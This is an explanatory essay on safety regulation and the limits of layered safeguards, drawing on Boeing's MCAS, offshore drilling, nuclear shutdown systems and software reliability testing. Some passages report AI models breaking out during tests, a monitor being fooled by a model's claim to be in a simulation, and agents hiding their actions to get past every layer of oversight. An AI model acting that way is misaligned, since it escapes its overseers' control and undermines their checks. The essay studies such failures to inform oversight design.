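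Some people at Boeing knew more about the risks of MCAS than the FAA did. In 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took over ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". In 2015 and 2016 engineers questioned the system's reliance on one sensor and asked whether pilots could counter repeated activations. One of those who raised concerns was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA. No rule specifically required any of them to tell the agency, and according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they did not.

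The FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures covered a false reading from one sensor. Whether such a reading counted as catastrophic depended on how quickly pilots reacted, and the FAA never received the simulator result most relevant to that question.

After the first crash, on 29 October 2018, incident reporting gave the FAA a chance to prevent a second. The Department of Transportation OIG found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after that first crash. The agency still let the aircraft fly, and grounded it only after the second crash, on 10 March 2019.

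The House report, written by the committee's Democratic staff, blames "regulatory capture", meaning that the FAA had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. The audit found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Both can be right, because the process left Boeing so much control over information that it could comply and still keep the most dangerous change out of view.

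### Delegation since the crashes

The reforms mostly try to get more information to the FAA sooner. According to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*, manufacturers must disclose all new systems and planned changes in one document at the start of certification. FAA staff now review each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit. Members can speak to FAA officials at any time, and their companies must investigate any attempt to interfere with them.

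Such pressure has continued. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. In September 2025 the FAA sought to fine Boeing $3.1 million for quality violations and for pressure on the certification unit. In one case, ArcaMax reported, another Boeing employee pushed a member of the unit to sign off an aircraft. The inspector general's page on the audit still lists two of the 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule on changed products, which had a gap that allowed MCAS to get through certification.

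The FAA has nevertheless returned one of the powers it took from Boeing. Starting on 20 July 2026, Boeing again issues the final airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX and 787. Before deciding, the FAA (2026) had Boeing and FAA inspectors issue certificates in alternate weeks, and over eight months it found comparable production quality under both. This was a sensible experiment of a kind regulators rarely run. But it tested only whether each aircraft matched the approved design, so an aircraft with the original MCAS, whose fault was in the design, would have passed.

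Regulators find it hard to avoid delegating work to a manufacturer that has most of the expertise. FAA head Bryan Bedford wants more inspectors to work in the factories instead of signing off aircraft at the end, according to Airways. The FAA (2026) reports that it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' likely behaviour for the MAX-7, a smaller version approved in August 2026.

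### The offshore regulator before Macondo

Until 2010, the same agency, the Minerals Management Service, leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and policed safety. More drilling furthered its leasing and revenue goals but made safety harder to police.

The agency was also small for the job. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, put its 2010 inspection budget at $23 million. About 55 inspectors covered drilling rigs, pipelines and more than 3,000 production platforms in the Gulf of Mexico, and each platform needed a visit at least once a year. The inspectors' helicopters could fly only about 80% of the time. The agency announced 99.9% of inspections in advance, partly to make sure a landing pad would be free, so operators had time to tidy up.

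Inspectors also faced personal pressure. Government investigators found that companies in the Gulf had offered inspectors gifts and jobs, and one inspector had negotiated for a job with a company while inspecting its platforms. Workers sometimes pleaded that a violation would cost them their bonus. Closing a large platform cost the company over $900,000 a day, but only about 2.4% of production inspections led to a closure.

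Muehlenbachs and colleagues used disruptions from bad weather to test whether sending more inspectors helps. When storms blocked part of a district, inspectors who had planned to go there joined colleagues elsewhere, so some platforms received larger teams for reasons unrelated to their safety. Adding an inspector led to more sanctions and more severe ones. Accidents also fell by a large amount in the following year, but they are so rare that the fall was not statistically significant. The effect of larger teams on accidents therefore remains uncertain.

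*The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Staubli, 2013), an earlier version of the study, found that inspectors who knew an operator better imposed milder sanctions. The inspectors may have grown too friendly with operators or learned which ones would fix problems without a penalty.

Before Macondo, the agency had also failed to tighten its standard enough in response to what it knew. In 2002 it received the consultants' review, which found that half of the blowout preventer shear rams reviewed were too weak for the pressure at the seabed. Eight years later, the Deepwater Horizon was still drilling with only one blind shear ram.

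After the spill, the government put leasing and safety in separate agencies and raised the regulator's budget to $50 million in 2012. The separation removes one conflict of interest, but the regulator's staff still get job offers from the industry, because it employs most of the people who understand the equipment.

### Regulating advanced AI

Government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and companies have to show that their products meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* contrasted this with AI, where developers mostly set their own limits and government oversight depended largely on voluntary commitments.

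Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. These powers strengthen the middle of the regulatory cycle, but the steps on either side are weaker. The law sets no tolerable frequency for a catastrophe, and developers do not need a licence to train or release a model, whereas nuclear operators need one to build a reactor.

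A fine deters a company only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule. If the Commission detected one violation in five, a fine of 3% of turnover would cost a company an average of 0.6% of turnover per violation, which it might accept to release a model before a rival. The power to keep a model off the European market probably deters companies more than fines do.

The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models may be the first major test. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as December 2026. Some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, so it does not cover the tests in which the break-ins began. If they are right, stronger enforcement can't fix the problem, because the gap is in the standard itself. The kill-switch bill in the US Congress has a similar gap.

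### Evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily given outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

The closest equivalent in nuclear power is the resident inspector, an NRC employee who works at the plant every day.

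| | Resident nuclear inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The regulator | An independent nonprofit | Four outside organisations |
| Why they have access | Federal rules require it | The company agreed to it | The company agreed to it |
| Extent of access | Same as regular plant employees | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope |
| Company's control over publication | No veto over the regulator's findings | No veto, but can require narrow redactions | Can redact confidential information and request delays |
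| Power to stop dangerous work | The NRC can order a shutdown | No legal power | No legal power |

METR's access looks similar to a resident inspector's, at least at Anthropic. The main difference is that a resident inspector's finding can lead to a penalty or a shutdown, whereas METR can publish its finding and hope that the company, its customers or a government responds. A company that dislikes a report could also narrow METR's access when they next negotiate an agreement.

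Members of Boeing's certification unit can exercise the FAA's legal authority, but they depend on Boeing for their pay and careers. METR's staff have an independent employer but no legal authority. A resident inspector has both an independent employer and the regulator's legal authority.

Daily contact can still weaken an independent inspector's judgement. The NRC has traditionally moved resident inspectors to another site after at most seven years, and the offshore regulator avoided sending the same inspector to a platform two years in a row. Rotation may be harder for AI evaluators because few people have the necessary skills, and METR already works with both companies.

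Some early evidence suggests that outside scrutiny helps. While preparing records for METR, Anthropic found a break-in that its own search had missed. One case isn't enough to estimate a detection rate, but it resembles the case of the generator at Waterford, where an inspection revealed something that the operator's reports had not.

### Speed and cost

Critics of regulation argue that it arrives late and then slows everything down. The history of dams supports the first claim. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the 1976 collapse of the Teton dam. Europe's postponed rules on high-risk AI systems are a more recent example of late regulation.

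The MAX-7 took almost a decade to approve. AI developers release new models every few months, so a review that long would be useless for them. But the FAA was not responsible for all of the wait, and at least some of the time went into removing hazards. The agency required Boeing to redesign an engine anti-ice system that could overheat and weaken the structure around the engine inlet, and to give pilots clearer warnings.

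The studies of workplace inspections provide the best evidence on cost, and it favours regulation. Neither the California study nor the study of the federal lottery found harm to the businesses. A federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. If each inspection prevented 0.8 serious injuries, OSHA spent about $4,250 per injury prevented, and if each prevented 2.4, it spent about $1,400. Neither figure includes what employers spent on improvements.

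That evidence concerns visits to businesses that are already running, so it does not cover products that a licensing system delays or keeps off the market, the effect that critics of AI regulation worry about most. Mistaken enforcement can also be expensive. An inspector who wrongly closed a large oil platform for a week would cost its owner more than $6 million, over a quarter of the offshore regulator's 2010 inspection budget.

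Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. A regulator of nuclear plants or AI companies could not use this method directly, because it has too few serious accidents to train such a model on.

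## Why combined safeguards fail together

Three safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands will all fail together once in a million demands if their failures are independent. Few people or devices are that reliable on their own, which is why combining ordinary safeguards is appealing. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three, they fail together about once in 1,000 demands, a thousand times as often.

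### Layer-of-protection analysis

Chemical companies usually estimate the combined effect of their safeguards with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst picks one accident, such as a burst vessel, estimates how many times a year something starts it, and multiplies that by the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of each safeguard that could stop it. The analyst then compares the resulting yearly frequency with a target (Health and Safety Laboratory [HSL], 2016). If pressure surges once a decade, the operator misses 1 surge in 10, and the automatic shutdown and relief valve each fail 1 time in 100, the calculated frequency is one burst in a million years.

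A safeguard counts in this calculation only if it is independent of the other safeguards and of whatever started the accident. For example, if a broken gauge causes the surge, an alarm that uses the same gauge does not count. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo‐independent protection layers in risk analysis* (2015) argues that excluding a partly dependent safeguard is too pessimistic, because it still stops some accidents, although treating it as fully independent would be too optimistic.

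In practice, analysts often underestimate risk. After petrol vapour exploded at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, operators of similar sites sent LOPA studies to the regulator. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined seven of them in detail in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* and found that some handled dependence inconsistently. Some analysts had split the cause of an overflow into several smaller errors and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent, which can make an overflow look unrealistically rare. Most analysts had not checked how much a wrong input would change the result.

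One of the sites received kerosene from ships. Site operators watched a gauge on each tank, and jetty operators listened for a separate high-level alarm. The sensors were independent, but both safeguards relied on people to stop the flow by hand, so both could fail if a valve would not close.

### The beta factor

Engineers describe shared failures with the beta factor (β), the share of a device's failures that strike all the duplicate devices at once. Suppose a vessel has two relief valves, either of which is enough. Each has one dangerous hidden failure per million hours, and technicians test both on the same day each year. If the valves fail independently, the chance that both are out of action t hours after a test is about (λt)², where λ is the failure rate. Averaged over the τ hours between tests, this gives

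PFD = (λτ)²/3 = 0.00876²/3 ≈ 0.000026.

To include shared failures, the analyst adds the PFD of a single imaginary device that fails at the rate βλ. A simplified formula from exida, a company that specialises in functional safety, has these two parts:

PFD = [(1 − β)λτ]²/3 + βλτ/2.

If 10% of failures are shared, the PFD is 0.000021 + 0.000438, or about 4.6 in 10,000. That is 18 times the figure for independent valves, which lowers the pair from SIL 4 to SIL 3. Shared failures account for 95% of the total.

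| Valves, of which one is enough | No shared failures | 1% shared | 10% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 230 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 230 |
| Two | 1 in 39,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 2,200 |
| Three | 1 in 6 million | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 2,300 |

When 10% of valve failures are shared, adding a third valve reduces the probability of failure on demand (PFD) by less than 5%. Halving that share, known as the beta factor, would nearly halve the PFD, so money is better spent on removing shared causes than on buying more valves.

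β is hard to estimate because shared failures are much rarer than single ones and a plant's own records contain little evidence about them. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) therefore bases its beta factors on operating experience from the petroleum industry and supplies checklists for particular types of equipment. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every device, when a real one may disable only two out of four.

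### How a reactor drops its control rods

Common-cause failures matter most where designers have already made independent failures very unlikely, as in reactor shutdown systems. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998) describes the system in American reactors made by Westinghouse. Electric power holds 40 to 60 control rods (or clusters of rods) above the core. If the power stops, the rods fall in and end the nuclear reaction.

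Several sets of sensors measure conditions such as pressure. When enough of them detect a problem, typically two out of four, two separate logic circuits each signal their own circuit breaker to open. The breakers are in series, so the reactor's control rods drop if either one opens.

Combined safeguards look extremely reliable on paper. In the late 1960s, American regulators thought a reactor would need to shut down and fail to do so less than once in a million years. An advisory committee warned in 1969 that common causes could make the true figure higher, and by 1973 the estimated probability that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed was about 7 in 100,000. If a reactor needs to shut down ten times a year, the average that regulators gave in the early 1980s, this means one failed shutdown per 1,400 reactor-years, about 700 times the once-in-a-million-years rate.

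Eide and colleagues later estimated a PFD of 2.2 in 100,000 for one Westinghouse design, with a 90% range from 0.6 to 5.7 in 100,000. They modelled it from component failures between 1984 and 1995, because no complete failure occurred in those years. Common-cause failures accounted for about 95% of the estimate. Without them, the estimate would be roughly 1 in 900,000.

Nearly half of the estimate came from the two electronic cards that send the final signal to the breakers. In 1989 maintenance work disabled both cards at one plant, but the reactor was shut down at the time and staff found the fault before restarting it. The manual shutdown button bypasses these cards, so including the operators in the estimate cuts the probability of failure on demand by 75%, to 5.5 in a million. That would meet Canada's limit of 1 in 100,000, which the automatic system alone would exceed.

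General Electric reactors have a different design but the same weakness. NRC's *General Electric Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* puts the probability of failure on demand (PFD) at 5.8 in a million and attributes less than 0.1% of that to independent failures. Manual shutdown helps less here, cutting the figure by about 55%, because the manual signal passes through some of the same relays and valves as the automatic one. Even a large number of control rods gives limited protection. At the Browns Ferry plant in 1980, 76 of 185 rods failed to insert fully because the water they had to displace drained into a shared space that was already partly full.

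### Salem, 1983

On 22 February 1983 the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey was starting up at 20% power when the water in a steam generator fell too low. The shutdown system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. About three seconds later an operator, who had seen the water falling, shut the reactor down by hand. According to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the events, investigators concentrated on the manual shutdown and missed the failed breakers.

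The plant restarted, and on 25 February both breakers failed again. This time the operators took 25 seconds to shut the reactor down. If each breaker had failed independently once in 1,000 demands, for example, the chance of both failing on two demands in a row would have been 1 in a trillion.

In both breakers, a latch had stuck in the device that opens the breaker when the device loses voltage. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* attributes this to wear from improper maintenance. The manual button worked because it also operated a second mechanism for opening the breakers, the shunt trip, which the automatic signal did not use. NRC estimated that the two events together had carried a 1 in 220 chance of damage to the reactor core.

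The warnings went back nine years. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued on the day of the second failure, lists earlier cases of a single breaker sticking at Salem and four other plants. After the first case, in 1973, Westinghouse recommended cleaning and inspecting the breakers about every six months and occasionally lubricating them lightly. Each time, a second breaker was still available, so the failure did not prevent a shutdown. But the breakers were identical, so when one stuck, it was a sign that the other might stick too, and having a backup made that sign easy to ignore.

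The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* reports that the NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine at the time. In July 1983 the agency told Westinghouse plants to make the automatic signal operate the shunt trip too. It also required plants to test the two mechanisms separately and to have procedures for analysing every unplanned shutdown before restarting.

A broader rule followed in 1984, after more than a decade of debate. Under NRC's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, every pressurized-water reactor, the type used at Salem, must have equipment that starts emergency feedwater and stops the turbine if the rods fail to drop. This equipment must be independent of the shutdown system and different in design. Reactors by two other manufacturers, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, must also have a second,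 different system to drop the rods. After Salem, NRC staff proposed extending that requirement to Westinghouse reactors (Minogue, 1983, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram*), but the rule still does not do so.

NRC records show that one participant at a meeting on the agency's response questioned how a second system would fix a failure caused by poor maintenance and poor management. A different mechanism would not stick for the same mechanical reason, but the same crew might neglect both systems. The cheaper changes seem to have worked on the breakers. Eide and colleagues later estimated that shared breaker failures contributed only 7% of the automatic system's probability of failure on demand.

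### Fukushima, 2011

The Salem breakers failed because they were in poor condition. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, an outside event destroyed equipment that had been working minutes earlier.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami more than twice as high as the plant's design allowed for flooded the site. Only one of the 13 emergency generators kept supplying power. Some of the others stayed dry, but the water had flooded the electrical panels that connected them to the reactors. The flooding also disabled batteries at several units. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down.

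The earthquake that created the need for backup power also produced the tsunami that destroyed it, so better generators, more frequent tests or more generators in the same basements would not have helped. This is why LOPA requires a safeguard to be independent of the initiating event as well as of the other safeguards.

The portable generators that American plants bought afterwards are estimated to have a roughly one-in-four chance of failing within 24 hours. But if a flood is certain to disable everything in the basement, a portable generator stored on higher ground would still prevent about three in four blackouts, while another generator in the basement would prevent none, however reliable it normally was.

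### Programs that make the same mistakes

Designers can protect computers from floods and electrical faults by putting them in separate places with separate power supplies. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that this makes it reasonable to expect physical failures to be independent. But computers that run the same program all have the same bugs. One response is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority answer.

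In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

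The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Working far apart gave little protection, since all the shared faults the researchers first analysed involved programs from both universities.

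The result provoked a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had followed a casual process, that the program was too small to allow much diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. They also pointed out that the critics' experiments had never tested whether programs fail independently, and that a NASA-led study of 20 programs had since reached the same conclusion as theirs.

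The NASA result is the strongest reply to the critics, because its programs were written using a process close to the one they recommended. The objection about size is stronger. Each version was a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson accepted that their result might not apply to other programs.

They also did not claim that extra versions are useless. In their data, a group of three versions with majority voting failed on average about 4 times in 100,000, about 17 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the group would have failed about once in a million. The benefit can be larger when disagreement alone triggers a safe state. Swedish railways, for example, used pairs of programs that turned the signals red if their results differed, so a pair was dangerous only when both programs made compatible mistakes.

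Cost used to limit N-version programming, but The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people are experimenting with the technique again. Twenty versions from one model may share more mistakes than twenty from different students, because the model's versions all reflect the same training.

### People, regulators and devices

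Safeguards of different kinds look more independent than two identical valves, but they often rely on the same information. Suppose a single pressure gauge feeds both the operator's display and the automatic shutdown. Let s be the chance that the gauge reads too low during a surge, a the chance that the operator misses a correct reading, and b the chance that the shutdown fails despite one. Then

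P(both fail) = s + (1 − s)ab.

Suppose an operator and an automatic shutdown both rely on the same pressure gauge. If the gauge fails in 1 in 200 surges and, when it works, the operator fails 1 time in 10 and the shutdown independently fails 1 time in 100, both safeguards fail in about 1 in 170 surges. A perfect operator would improve this only to 1 in 200. Giving the shutdown its own independent gauge would improve it to about 1 in 640. A spring-loaded relief valve doesn't need a gauge, because the pressure itself pushes it open.

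Regulators can depend on the same information too. An inspector who reads the plant's pressure log will find nothing wrong if the gauge is stuck. The NRC still said in its bulletin after the second Salem failure that nobody could tell whether the breakers had worked on 22 February. Only later reviews established that they had not. Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX, the pilots' manual and the FAA's approval all depended on Boeing's understanding of one piece of software. An error in that understanding weakened all three safeguards, which were supposed to check one another.

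AI monitors raise the same problem because developers often use one model to check another, and the two may have similar training and blind spots. Suppose a tenth of an agent's harmful actions come from a mistaken belief that the monitor shares, and the monitor misses all of them. If it misses only 1% of the rest, its overall miss rate is 10.9%. The Anthropic monitor that accepted a model's claim to be in a simulation had this kind of blind spot.

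Adding people helps only if they notice problems that other safeguards miss, and Anthropic's testers caught few of the dangerous commands that its automated check had missed. Deliberate evasion makes safeguards more likely to fail together, because an attacker, or an agent that hides its actions, can keep looking for an approach that gets past every layer.

### Diversity, separation and staggered testing

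Diversity means using safeguards that work in different ways, so that one design fault or one kind of wear is less likely to disable them all. For example, a developer could combine a monitor that reads an AI agent's reasoning with a log of its network connections, which doesn't depend on what the agent claims. Diversity reduces the beta factor but rarely brings it to zero, because different devices can still share a power supply, a maintenance crew or a mistaken specification.

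Physically separating safeguards protects against causes that act in one place, such as fires and floods, but only if everything each safeguard needs is separated too. At Fukushima, some backup generators stayed dry, but the flood disabled their electrical panels.

Staggered testing means testing duplicate devices at different times. If technicians test one relief valve every January and the other every July, and check both whenever either has failed, a shared fault stays hidden for an average of three months instead of six. If 10% of the valves' failures are shared, this halves the probability of failure on demand (PFD), from 4.6 to 2.3 in 10,000. Staggering the tests also makes a technician less likely to repeat a mistake on both valves in one visit.

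Testing a sample regularly has a similar benefit. General Electric reactors had to test a tenth of their control rods every four months, and the NRC believes this helped to reveal several faults in the valves that drive the rods before the faults became catastrophic. If a slowly developing fault has affected a fifth of 185 rods, a random test of 18 has about a 98% chance of finding it. But sampling gives no warning of failures with a sudden cause, such as an earthquake.

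### When extra layers make things worse

Every added safeguard can itself break, act at the wrong time or need maintenance. With two breakers in series, either can shut the reactor down by mistake, so unnecessary shutdowns become more frequent. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX to improve its handling, and that software contributed to the aircraft's crashes.

An extra safeguard can also make people less careful about the others. Suppose an operator who misses 1 surge in 100 gets an automatic backup that fails 1 time in 10. The two should then fail together once in 1,000 surges. If the operator relaxes and starts to miss 1 in 20, they fail together once in 200, so the failure rate is cut by half instead of by 90%. If the operator misses more than 1 in 10, the plant is less safe than it was without the backup.

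Some advocates of N-version programming proposed using less-tested programs and relying on redundancy to catch their faults. Avizienis suggested that combining versions that had skipped the usual testing might reduce costs while increasing reliability, and Knight and Leveson mention a proposal to buy programs by mail order from hobbyists. These savings depend on the versions having independent faults. A team that cuts testing because it has three versions may leave in place faults that all three share.

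## How much reliability can be demonstrated

Suppose two relief valves have each opened correctly in 20 tests, but one would never fail and the other fails on average once in 100 demands. The less reliable valve had an 82% chance of passing all 20 tests. The plant's engineers can't tell from these results which valve is better, so they can't claim the higher reliability for either.

A safeguard can be far more reliable than anyone can show. This matters most when regulators ask for failure rates too low for any practical test to confirm.

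### The rule of three

If a device fails with probability p on each demand, and demands are independent, it passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is below p, a tester needs so many failure-free tests that a device with a PFD of p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so

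n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in n takes about 3n tests without a failure. A claim of 1 in 100 takes about 300 failure-free tests, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. For 99% confidence, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.6. To confirm by experience that American nuclear weapons meet their limit of one explosion per million accidents, the military would need about three million accidents without an explosion, but it has had only 32 serious accidents.

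More modest claims can be demonstrated. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a power company that volunteered to show that a reactor's shutdown software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. Showing this with 99% confidence takes 4,603 demands without a failure, which a simulator could supply. The reliability target was this low because the reactor also had a simpler shutdown system that used no software.

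If the software fails during such a test, engineers have to fix the fault and test again. Littlewood and Wright argue that repeating the same test can be too lenient, because a system tested enough times will eventually pass by luck. Under their alternative, if the software fails on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system must complete another 5,635 without failing. If it fails on the last demand, the repaired system must complete only 2,033 more. Both figures hold only if the repair did not introduce a new fault.

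The rule of three also assumes that the tests resemble real demands and that the tester notices every failure. If the tester overlooks half of them, the number of tests needed doubles to 6/p. A confidence limit also doesn't predict how often the system will fail. Someone who is 99% sure that the PFD is below 1 in 1,000 still allows a 1% chance that it is higher. If the system always failed in that case, the average PFD would be at least 1 in 100.

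### A million years of testing

For a device that runs continuously, the rule of three applies to hours of operation instead of demands. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered flight software that may fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion. At that rate, the mean time to failure is 10 billion hours, so a test on one computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before the first failure. The average would be 114,000 years with ten computers, about as many as budgets usually allow, and 114 years with 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement would take three times as long, with no failures.

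Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one per 10 million hours. To demonstrate even that threshold rate, one computer would have to run for about 3,400 years without failing.

Programs become more reliable as programmers remove bugs. Extrapolating from that improvement doesn't make very high reliability practical to demonstrate, even if the trend continues perfectly, because a bug has to cause a failure before anyone can fix it. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from data on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08%. Flight software that reads its inputs ten times a second needs a figure below 3 in a million billion. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between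 45,000 and 680,000 years.

Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command-and-control system in which raising the mean time to failure by a factor of 3.6 took almost 12 times as much testing. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

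Another shortcut is to test duplicate programs separately and multiply their failure rates. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, the calculated rate would be about a thousand times too low, but a century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

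### Systems that escape the problem

Testing time depends heavily on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated the average time needed to see one failure in a system that meets the same target, if each test takes a tenth of a second.

| How often the system receives an input | Expected testing time |
|---|---|
| Ten times a second | 1.14 million years |
| Once a minute | 1,900 years |
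| Once an hour | 32 years |
| Once a day | 1.3 years |
| Once a month | 16 days |

An emergency shutdown system can be like the last row, because it acts so rarely that testers can run through centuries of demands in a few weeks. A flight computer's testing can't be compressed this way because it has to read its sensors many times a second. The table is optimistic, since slower systems usually do more computing for each input and somebody has to check each answer.

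Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that faster computers allow testing to demonstrate reliability in more cases than before. Showing with 99% confidence that a program fails on no more than one input in a million takes 4.61 million tests without a failure. Ashmore ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a machine with 32 cores would finish in under eight minutes. If a program is small enough, testers can try every possible input. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off settings has about 134 million possible inputs, which the same machine could cover in under four hours.

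Ashmore also shows why even a rough figure is useful. Suppose a system fails if a certain part breaks, or if its software and a mechanical backup both fail. The part breaks 1 time in 100,000, and the backup fails 1 time in 100. Analysts commonly give software an implausibly low failure rate, such as 1 in 10³¹, which makes the part look like the whole problem, so engineers would work on improving it. But if the evidence supports only 1 in 100 for the software, the software and backup fail together 1 time in 10,000, ten times as often as the part breaks.

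In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had moved the limits on what can be demonstrated, and said they had never proposed a fixed limit. But once testers can run millions of cases, the main doubts are whether the simulated inputs are realistic and whether the program that checks the outputs is correct. Requirements had also become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system with a probability of failure on demand of one in a billion, a hundred times lower than the figure for the Sizewell B plant two decades earlier.

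### What earlier experience adds

Engineers rarely know nothing about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics gives them a way to count what they already believe. Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who has no prior view of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 99% chance of lasting another ten. For its chance of failing in the next ten hours to be one in a billion, it would already have to have run for about 10 billion hours without failure.

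An observer who has more confidence in a system before testing will have more afterwards, but that initial confidence needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, after only 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, must essentially believe the system can achieve the million before the test begins. A developer's record gives limited support for such a belief. If a method has produced a good enough system in all n of its previous uses, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it works next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten uses, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next system falls short.

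Aviation regulators exempted software from numerical reliability requirements, and the industry's software standard set none because no available method of estimating software errors was trustworthy enough. Britain certified the Airbus A320, which depends on its flight computers, although *Design for Validation* quotes a senior official at the aviation authority admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software. Littlewood and Strigini object that following good practice does not show that the resulting software is reliable enough. They suggest designing the larger system so that no computer needs such extreme reliability. Draft British nuclear guidance took this approach in the early 1990s by barring assessors from ever assuming a probability of failure on demand lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety software.

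### Errors in the argument itself

When tests can't settle the matter, engineers and scientists calculate the risk from theory. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The total is

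0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's own figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Lowering the calculated figure further makes practically no difference. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 1 in 10⁴⁰. With the same allowance for error, the total would still be one in a million.

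A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that leading journals get. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, although lives depend on it. A flaw can be in the theory, the model built from it or the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

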